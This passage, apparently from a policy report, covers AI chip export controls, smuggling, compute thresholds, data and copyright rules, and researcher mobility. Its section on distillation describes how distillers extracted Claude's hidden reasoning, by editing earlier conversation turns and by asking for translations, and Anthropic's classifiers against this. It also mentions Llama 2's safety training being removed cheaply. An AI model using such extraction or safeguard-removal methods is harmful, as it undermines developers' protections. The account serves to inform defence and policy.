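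Chips are much easier to control before they leave the manufacturer than after they have been resold several times. Once a chip has left, restricting it requires knowing where it went, and the American controls have had most of their trouble at that stage.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) record most of the main steps.

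| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider definition of the chips that need a licence | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
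| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | Tighter |

The first rules defined a controlled chip by its technical specifications, so companies could design chips that stayed within the limits. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS recognised by 2023 that it had relied too heavily on the specifications of individual chips. The controls were also meant to hold China's manufacturers at 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the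 Chinese company SMIC. SMIC had no access to ASML's best machines, so it used older ones and split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 restriction. The US government reversed it within three months, but the Chinese government then limited imports of the chip.

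The H200 is much more powerful. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with a 25 percent payment to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS required the Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, required an independent American laboratory to test the chips, and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so filling the quota would increase China's compute by nearly half.

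China may not want as many Nvidia H200 chips as US export rules allow. When the US eased its review of H200 exports, White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's AI server market while Nvidia retreated.

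### Smuggling

Nvidia long denied that anyone was diverting its best chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

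Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country and slightly more than SpaceXAI had at the time. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. It comes from two separate calculations:

- The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Nearly half of the total comes from one indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Megaspeed accounts for most of the rest. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites.
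- The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the amount each is likely to sell. Dealers are fairly easy to find because selling the chips is legal in China and they want customers.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the second method builds on earlier work by CNAS and both may count some of the same chips. Much of the uncertainty is about how many cases remain undiscovered. Epoch AI estimates that investigators may have caught anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of them.

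Online listings and trade records also suggest that controlled chips are reaching China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although sellers may exaggerate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, in trade records for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

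Congress is considering a technical remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check that chips are where they should be, using methods such as inspections, written declarations or a signal from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says the company's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

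The details of the Chip Security Act matter as much as its feasibility. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose inspections as the only method, and that the bill calls for "periodic" ones. A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can borrow the missing servers for the day. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

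### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, the controls generally let Chinese companies rent chips over the internet in places such as Malaysia instead of smuggling them in. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out these rentals. BIS (2026) described its new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that gives

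1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At a third of peak speed, those chips would take about 17 months to match the estimated training compute of Kimi K3. The rule therefore rules out unlicensed rental for large training runs but leaves room for a good deal of research. A company could try to rent 700 chips in each of several places, so BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

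Enforcement will depend on what suppliers know, because the rule covers transactions in which the exporter has "knowledge" of the end use, and a customer's ultimate owner can be hard to trace. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which should make the chips harder to smuggle or rent.

### China's own chips

Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Sastry and colleagues warned that controls could in time produce a separate supply chain outside US influence. So far the restrictions have created a captive market for Huawei, but it has not had enough chips to meet the demand.

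Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If it has to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest.

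The memory shortage affects the dispute over selling the H200 to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which makes sense if they take customers from Huawei. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up and the controls should stay. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's compute without displacing a Huawei chip. McGuire's argument is stronger for the next few years, though Kessler's would become stronger if Chinese memory production grew faster than Epoch AI expects.

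Nobody can observe how much compute China would have without the controls. But smugglers wouldn't take the risk, and Chinese buyers wouldn't pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, if they could get enough chips legally. The controls have probably made compute scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off the supply, which fits with Chinese models trailing by months rather than years.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

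Export controls restrict chips, while under other rules the amount of compute used to train a model determines whether it gets regulators' attention. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, and it gives a rough idea of the model's ability.

| Law | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report to the federal government |
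| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations | The law presumes "systemic risk", and developers must assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |

The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold for biological models out of concern that a small specialised model could help someone design a weapon. At the late-2024 price of $1.95 an hour per H100, with the chips running at a third of peak speed, 10^25 operations cost about $8 million and 10^26 cost about $82 million. A threshold at either level exempts hobbyists and nearly all university laboratories.

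Compute thresholds are an imperfect guide to how capable a model is. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which are speculative for the American models, put Grok 4 above both the European and Californian thresholds. They put GPT-5, a more capable model, above only the European one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was below both but scored only 2 points less than Grok 4 on Epoch's index.

A fixed compute threshold misses more capable models as methods improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Regulators can't keep up by lowering the threshold every year, because the largest runs are growing at the same time and a low threshold would soon cover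 hundreds of ordinary models.

Thresholds also miss much of what labs now do after pre-training. Distillation and longer reasoning on each question can greatly improve a model's performance while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Modifying a model can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and one chip.

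Sastry and colleagues reply that the compute needed for a given ability falls over time, but the compute needed to reach the frontier doesn't. The most capable models of any year will still come from the few developers with the most compute, so a rising threshold can still identify them. That defence works for new dangers, which are likely to appear first at the frontier. But it fails for known dangers that arise at a fixed level of ability, because the compute needed to reach that level falls threefold each year and will eventually drop below any threshold. A threshold therefore works best as a first filter that regulators use to choose which models to test. Counting a developer's total research compute would catch more of what labs do after pre-training, but would require much more reporting.

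### How much compute new ideas have needed

If better methods keep weakening the thresholds, a government might try to slow their development by limiting the compute available for experiments. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested how well this would have worked in the past. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute for the experiments in each innovation's original paper and recorded the hardware.

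| Innovation | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits words into reusable pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | The network design behind modern language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a large model's training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |
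| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the Transformer's main calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

The Transformer's inventors used one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and their inventors could show this without training a model. Some of these, such as ZeRO, still needed many chips at once, so a limit on hardware would stop different ideas than a limit on total operations.

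Barnett then found that limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. Eight H100s could do all the arithmetic for GPT-2 in about four days, so both caps are extremely strict by today's standards. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

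The study probably understates how much compute research needs. It counts only published experiments, while a lab may run dozens of failed ones for each success. It leaves out later work to confirm that an idea still helps at full scale, and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. It also gives every idea equal weight, so the half that compute limits would have ruled out could hold most of the benefit, especially if scale-dependent methods matter as much as Epoch AI suspects. Barnett points to one error in the opposite direction, because researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

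The compute used to develop innovations is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Barnett writes that a cap at that level might slow progress, although it would be 10 to 100 times below what frontier training runs used in 2025.

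### Caps on experiment compute

These numbers matter for the proposals to slow frontier development that followed Dario Amodei's call for coordination in September 2026. Dean and Larsen's plan is the most relevant because it would have labs move compute away from research that makes models more capable. Its success depends on how much compute they would have to move.

On Barnett's figures, a cap on compute would have to be very strict to hold back innovation. Suppose the median innovation of 2028 takes 10^24 operations, and each success comes with a hundred failures of the same size. The total is about 10^26 operations, which Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could perform in a day and a half. If a cap left Anthropic a tenth of those chips for experiments, it could still run enough experiments for one such innovation about every two weeks.

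The research production functions imply a larger effect. Under Greenblatt's weights, a lab that kept its researchers but lost nine-tenths of its experiment compute would progress at 35 percent of its former speed (0.1^0.45). If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, the figure is 10 percent. If AI systems meanwhile increased research labour tenfold, the lab would be slightly faster than it was originally under Greenblatt's weights, but would stay at 10 percent with fixed proportions. A cap is therefore most dependable if labour and compute are complements, and AI researchers are also least likely to cause a runaway acceleration in that case. Whether a cap would work thus depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is disputed.

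Barnett's evidence comes from research that people did, mostly in conditions unlike those of a frontier lab in 2026, so it is not a reliable forecast for labs where AI systems do research. It does show that a modest cap on compute is unlikely to do much to hold back ideas that need few chips. Barnett suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

### Public compute

Governments also use compute for the opposite purpose, to widen access to AI. The American proposal for a National AI Research Resource and the European Union's programme of AI "gigafactories" both aim to give universities, start-ups or local companies access to chips they couldn't afford to buy.

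Public machines are small next to a frontier lab's. The table below compares three of them with the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long each would take to do all the arithmetic in Grok 4's training, running at a third of peak speed. The European Commission described a gigafactory in 2025 as a site with about 100,000 advanced chips, and the table assumes these are from Nvidia's GB200 generation.

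| Computing resource | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's | Time for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | about 5,400 | 0.3% | over 4 years |
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 | 1.4% | 1 year |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 250,000 | 15% | 5 weeks |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 100% | 5 days |

A single gigafactory could handle a final training run on the scale of 2025, but it could not also run a frontier lab's experiments and serve its customers. It would take seven to match the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In the United States, the $2.25 billion that supporters wanted for the National AI Research Resource would have covered only about three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

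Barnett's study suggests a more achievable goal for public compute, which is to let outside researchers keep inventing and testing methods. The planned scale can support this. If the typical new idea in 2028 takes 1,000 H100s, a machine like JUPITER could support 24 such projects at once. The companies with the most chips will still be better placed to exploit whatever those researchers publish.

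### Whether compute control strengthens those who already have it

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that central control over compute could entrench powerful governments and companies. A government that can switch off a data centre can use that power against opponents, and large companies can lobby for rules that burden smaller rivals. They also note that a remote off-switch would be a target for hackers.

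The record of the export controls gives this objection some support. Washington restricted sales of the H20 and lifted the restriction three months later. It approved sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, which gives the government a financial interest in sales it regulates on security grounds. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. The rule may be justified as a defence against smuggling, but it favours companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

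However, leaving compute unregulated would not disperse it. Five American companies held 71 percent of it by the end of 2025 without any policy meant to produce that result. Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards that answer part of the objection, including exemptions for small-scale computing, regular reviews of what the rules cover, and legal procedures that limit officials' discretion. The objection also applies much less to a duty to report large training runs, which gives the public information about companies that are already powerful, than to export licensing, which lets one government decide who may have the chips.

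A cap on experiment compute could be set as a share of each company's chips or as a fixed number of chips. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If each company could use a tenth of its chips for experiments, OpenAI would keep that 2.8-fold advantage, and the law would prevent SpaceXAI from devoting a larger share of its chips to catching up. A limit of 100,000 chips for every lab would put the two companies level. But any agreement would need the cooperation of the labs with the most compute, which would lose the most under a fixed limit.

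## Rules on data, model outputs and the hiring of researchers

Governments turned to chips first because chips are easy to find, withhold and count, and few companies make them. Governments, courts and companies have also tried to control data, the outputs of finished models, and the movement of researchers. These are harder to control because they do worse on the same four tests, which Sastry and colleagues set out for compute.

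| Test | Data | Model outputs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Poor: a copied dataset fits on a few drives | Partial: a seller sees its own traffic, but resellers hide the real buyer | Good for the person, poor for what the person knows |
| Excludability | Good for private records, poor for anything already published | Good before the sale, poor after it | A state can refuse a visa, but an employer can't make staff stay |
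| Quantifiability | Tokens are easy to count, but the count says little about usefulness | Same as for data | Headcounts ignore differences in skill |
| Concentrated supply | Low for web text, high for search and social media records | High at the frontier, lower once open-weight models catch up | Low: universities in many countries train researchers |

The 15 trillion tokens that trained Llama 3 take up about 60 terabytes and fit on a few hard drives, while the chips for a run of that size fill a large building. An inspector who found the drives would still have to judge the quality of the text. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 42 percent of the top fifth of AI researchers worked at American institutions in 2022 and 28 percent at Chinese ones. No country could cut the others off from researchers the way the United States and its allies can cut them off from chipmaking machines.

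### Google's search data

In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued a final judgment that December. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Google must limit its default contracts to one year and share its search index and some user data with "Qualified Competitors". It must also supply them with search results and text advertisements. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, impose choice screens or ban all payments for default placement, according to a court opinion published by the Justice Department.

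AI companies can also qualify for the data if they show that they will use it to compete with Google in search or AI, according to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. An index helps a chatbot find pages when it searches the web for a user, and click records help it choose among them. Neither adds much to pre-training, because the leading labs have already copied the public web. The data may therefore help an AI company win customers from Google, but it won't bring the company much closer to the frontier.

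The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that, even in search, a rival would gain less from Google's data than from overcoming users' inertia. The one-year limit on contracts addresses some of that inertia by giving rivals a yearly chance to bid, but Google can still pay for placement, including for its generative AI products.

The appeals court may change or overturn the remedy. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that Google gave notice of appeal in January 2026 and filed its main brief in May. Google also asked to suspend data sharing and syndication during the appeal, arguing that they would endanger users' privacy and make advertising fraud harder to detect, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The government, which thinks the remedies are too weak, wants the court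 to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about what the judgment requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained the enforcers' proposals go further than the judge intended.

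The judgment lasts six years, and most of it took effect in mid-2026, 180 days after entry, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. A start-up that builds a product on Google's data could therefore lose access to it if Google's appeal succeeds, and will lose access in the early 2030s even if the appeal fails.

### European duties to share data

The European Union imposed a similar duty earlier. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer rival search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair terms and with personal data anonymised. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether AI chatbot providers qualify to receive it.

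Anonymising search data removes much of its value. A small search engine most needs to learn from rare searches, because it seldom sees them, but these are also the most likely to identify somebody, as when a search includes a person's name and illness. Google responded by leaving out queries that only a few people had made. DuckDuckGo, a rival that wants the data, says this removes about 99 percent of distinct queries. A stricter privacy rule therefore weakens the sharing duty, and regulators have to decide how to balance the two.

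The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products such as cars and farm machinery obtain the data they generate and pass it to a company of their choice. This resembles the consumer ownership that Jones and Tonetti recommend, but the recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product. A driver could give driving records to an insurer or a repair shop, but a rival carmaker couldn't use them to build a better car. The Act therefore rules out roughly the trade that produces the gains in Jones and Tonetti's example. It also bars the largest platforms from receiving data this way. The Act should help repair firms and give users more say over their records, but it does little to change who can build a frontier model.

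### Copyright and the price of text

American courts haven't settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled, in a suit that authors brought against Anthropic, that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. He held that Anthropic could also scan print books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm. He warned that training without permission would often be illegal, since models could flood the market with competing books.

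Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. It agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to retrain or withdraw any model. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

A payment of that size is a much greater burden for a small lab than for a large one. It equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but about seven times Epoch AI's estimate of Z.ai's spending on research and development compute. Licence fees are also a greater burden for smaller labs. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or roughly $50 million a year. That is 0.3 percent of OpenAI's 2025 compute bill, but about a third of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute.

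Paying for text favours large labs unless prices depend on the buyer's size, because a lab with little compute gets no discount for training a smaller model. Exclusive rights would increase this advantage, but so far many publishers have preferred to sell the same archive several times, as Reddit did when it licensed its forums to both Google and OpenAI.

Alsup's ruling gives labs a cheaper option. If a lab may buy used books, scan them and train on them, a million books would cost $10 million at an assumed $10 each, which a small lab can afford. At the settlement's $3,000 a book, they would cost $3 billion. Whether copyright is a barrier to new labs therefore depends on how courts interpret fair use, and they may rule differently on different uses. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used another company's legal summaries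 to build a competing search tool.

The strongest arguments for paying authors when AI is trained on their work are that they deserve a share of what it makes possible and that they may write less without payment. Both hold even if payment does not spread control over AI. Late enforcement of copyright tends to leave the leaders in place and raise costs for companies following them, because companies that trained early keep their models.

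### Technical defences against distillation

A lab's outputs are harder to protect than its private data, because it has to sell them to earn money. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude and said that closing their accounts didn't work because resellers ran networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and replaced each account it closed. The resellers also mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

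In October, Anthropic described a different approach in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It tries to make each account less useful to a distiller, mainly by protecting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Distillers want this text more than the final answers because it shows a model how to work through a problem. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), relays a test in which a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while a student that saw only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The full reasoning is therefore worth hiding, but summaries still leave a distiller with a capable model.

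Anthropic's defences work in three ways:

- "Preserved thinking" stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to coax out hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's support page, it covers every API account (one that uses Claude through software) on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and only accounts created since 31 August on slightly older ones.
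- Classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.
- Repeat offenders get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that the most accurate classifiers block.

Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of about 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers collect. Even if that is right, a campaign of 130 billion tokens, roughly the size of MiniMax's, would still collect 13 billion after a 90 percent fall, which is more than the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. After a 99 percent fall, it would collect only 1.3 billion. The figure also can't include distillers that Anthropic fails to recognise.

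The defences cost Anthropic revenue. A false-positive rate just under 0.1 percent would block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, which Anthropic could otherwise charge for. The company also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A competitor without such defences keeps that kind of revenue and may pick up some of the customers Anthropic rejected. Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Distillers can also use the best open-weight models, and no company can block access to those once people have downloaded them.

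### What governments have done about distillation

American officials have so far mostly published accusations and drafted laws. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and the American models each had targeted (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). A bipartisan bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation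 attacks*).

By mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou adds that David Sacks, the technology adviser, thought companies' own defences might reduce the need for government action.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation isn't illegal and that developers everywhere use it, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. The proposed Act relies heavily on breaches of those terms. 商傳媒's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) ("US bill against AI model theft raises doubts and may hinder innovation") reports two objections. The first is that federal sanctions would rest on private contracts, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. The second is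 that the public list could depend on accusations from AI companies, without independent evidence. Critics would limit the law to cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, which would cover the resellers' networks but not ordinary research.

Enforcement is even weaker abroad. In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American plan would frighten Chinese labs. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends tying the policy to access to advanced chips and adding ways to hold companies accountable. The proposal's advantage is that officials can trace chips far more easily than the text a model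 learned from.

Whether these rules change who leads depends on how much distillation has helped. An investigation by two House committees, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that distillation was only one of several factors. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should settle this question before they lock in new restrictions. Epoch AI's estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold supports a position between those of the committees and Reuters' sources.

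New safeguards against distillation may already have delayed one Chinese model. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. The same person expected new American limits on renting chips to delay GLM-5.5 further. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This evidence comes from anonymous accounts of two companies, but it points to chip limits at least as much as to distillation safeguards.

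Congress is also considering limits on who may use Chinese models. Zhou reports that a bill introduced in October would ban federal agencies from using them, and that a proposed defence law would extend a Defense Department ban to models derived from them. Such bans could reduce Chinese labs' sales, but they don't stop anyone from training a model. They are also hard to enforce, because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it.

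If the technical defences work, they protect an existing lead. They also affect competitors outside China, because OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models wherever the competitor is based. American start-ups that can't afford their own frontier training runs would also lose a way to catch up.

### Visas and limits on travel

Governments can restrict immigration far more easily than they can restrict what researchers know. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, when the worker is outside the country. The rule was initially set to last one year. The payment equals 29 percent of the first year's salary for a junior scientist earning $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, and two-thirds for someone earning $150,000 at a start-up. Such a rule favours the richest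 employers, however it affects the total number of researchers who come.

The best evidence on what companies do when they can't get visas comes from an earlier tightening of the rules. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired about 0.4 extra employees abroad for each H-1B worker they couldn't bring in, especially in Canada, India and China. The companies therefore kept some of the skill that the United States lost. Glennon studied skilled workers in general, and frontier labs may behave differently if they want their researchers in one building. No one has made a comparable measurement for AI researchers under the new fee.

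The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Despite years of political tension, 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025. The study can't show how many others decided never to come to the United States.

China has tried to keep AI researchers from going abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A year later the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

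Nobody has measured the effect of these limits. DeepSeek has kept its core team, but that could be because the limits work or because it pays well and its staff like working there. Researchers can still join other Chinese labs, and knowledge still leaves through the papers and model weights DeepSeek publishes. The limits mainly affect which country has the researchers, while Chinese companies remain free to compete for them.

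### Non-compete clauses and trade secrets

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California doesn't enforce such clauses, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters there. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

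Changes in state law show how much non-compete clauses affect workers' movement. Michigan accidentally began to allow them in 1985 when it repealed an older statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there became 8 percent less likely to change jobs than inventors in states that still refused to enforce the clauses. Marx and colleagues later found that Michigan also lost inventors to those states. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that job mobility then rose by 11 percent and new hires' pay by 4 percent. These moderate effects suggest that strict enforcement can keep some skilled people in their jobs while driving others out of the region.

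Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can use non-compete agreements, while its Californian competitors can't. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the company had kept some departing staff from working for competitors for up to a year, on full pay. A year is longer than the several months by which Chinese labs usually trail, and far longer than OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted. After a year, researchers still have their skill and judgement, but many of the secrets they know are out of date. Banning non-competes therefore spreads ideas faster between labs, though it also makes it easier for the richest labs to recruit.

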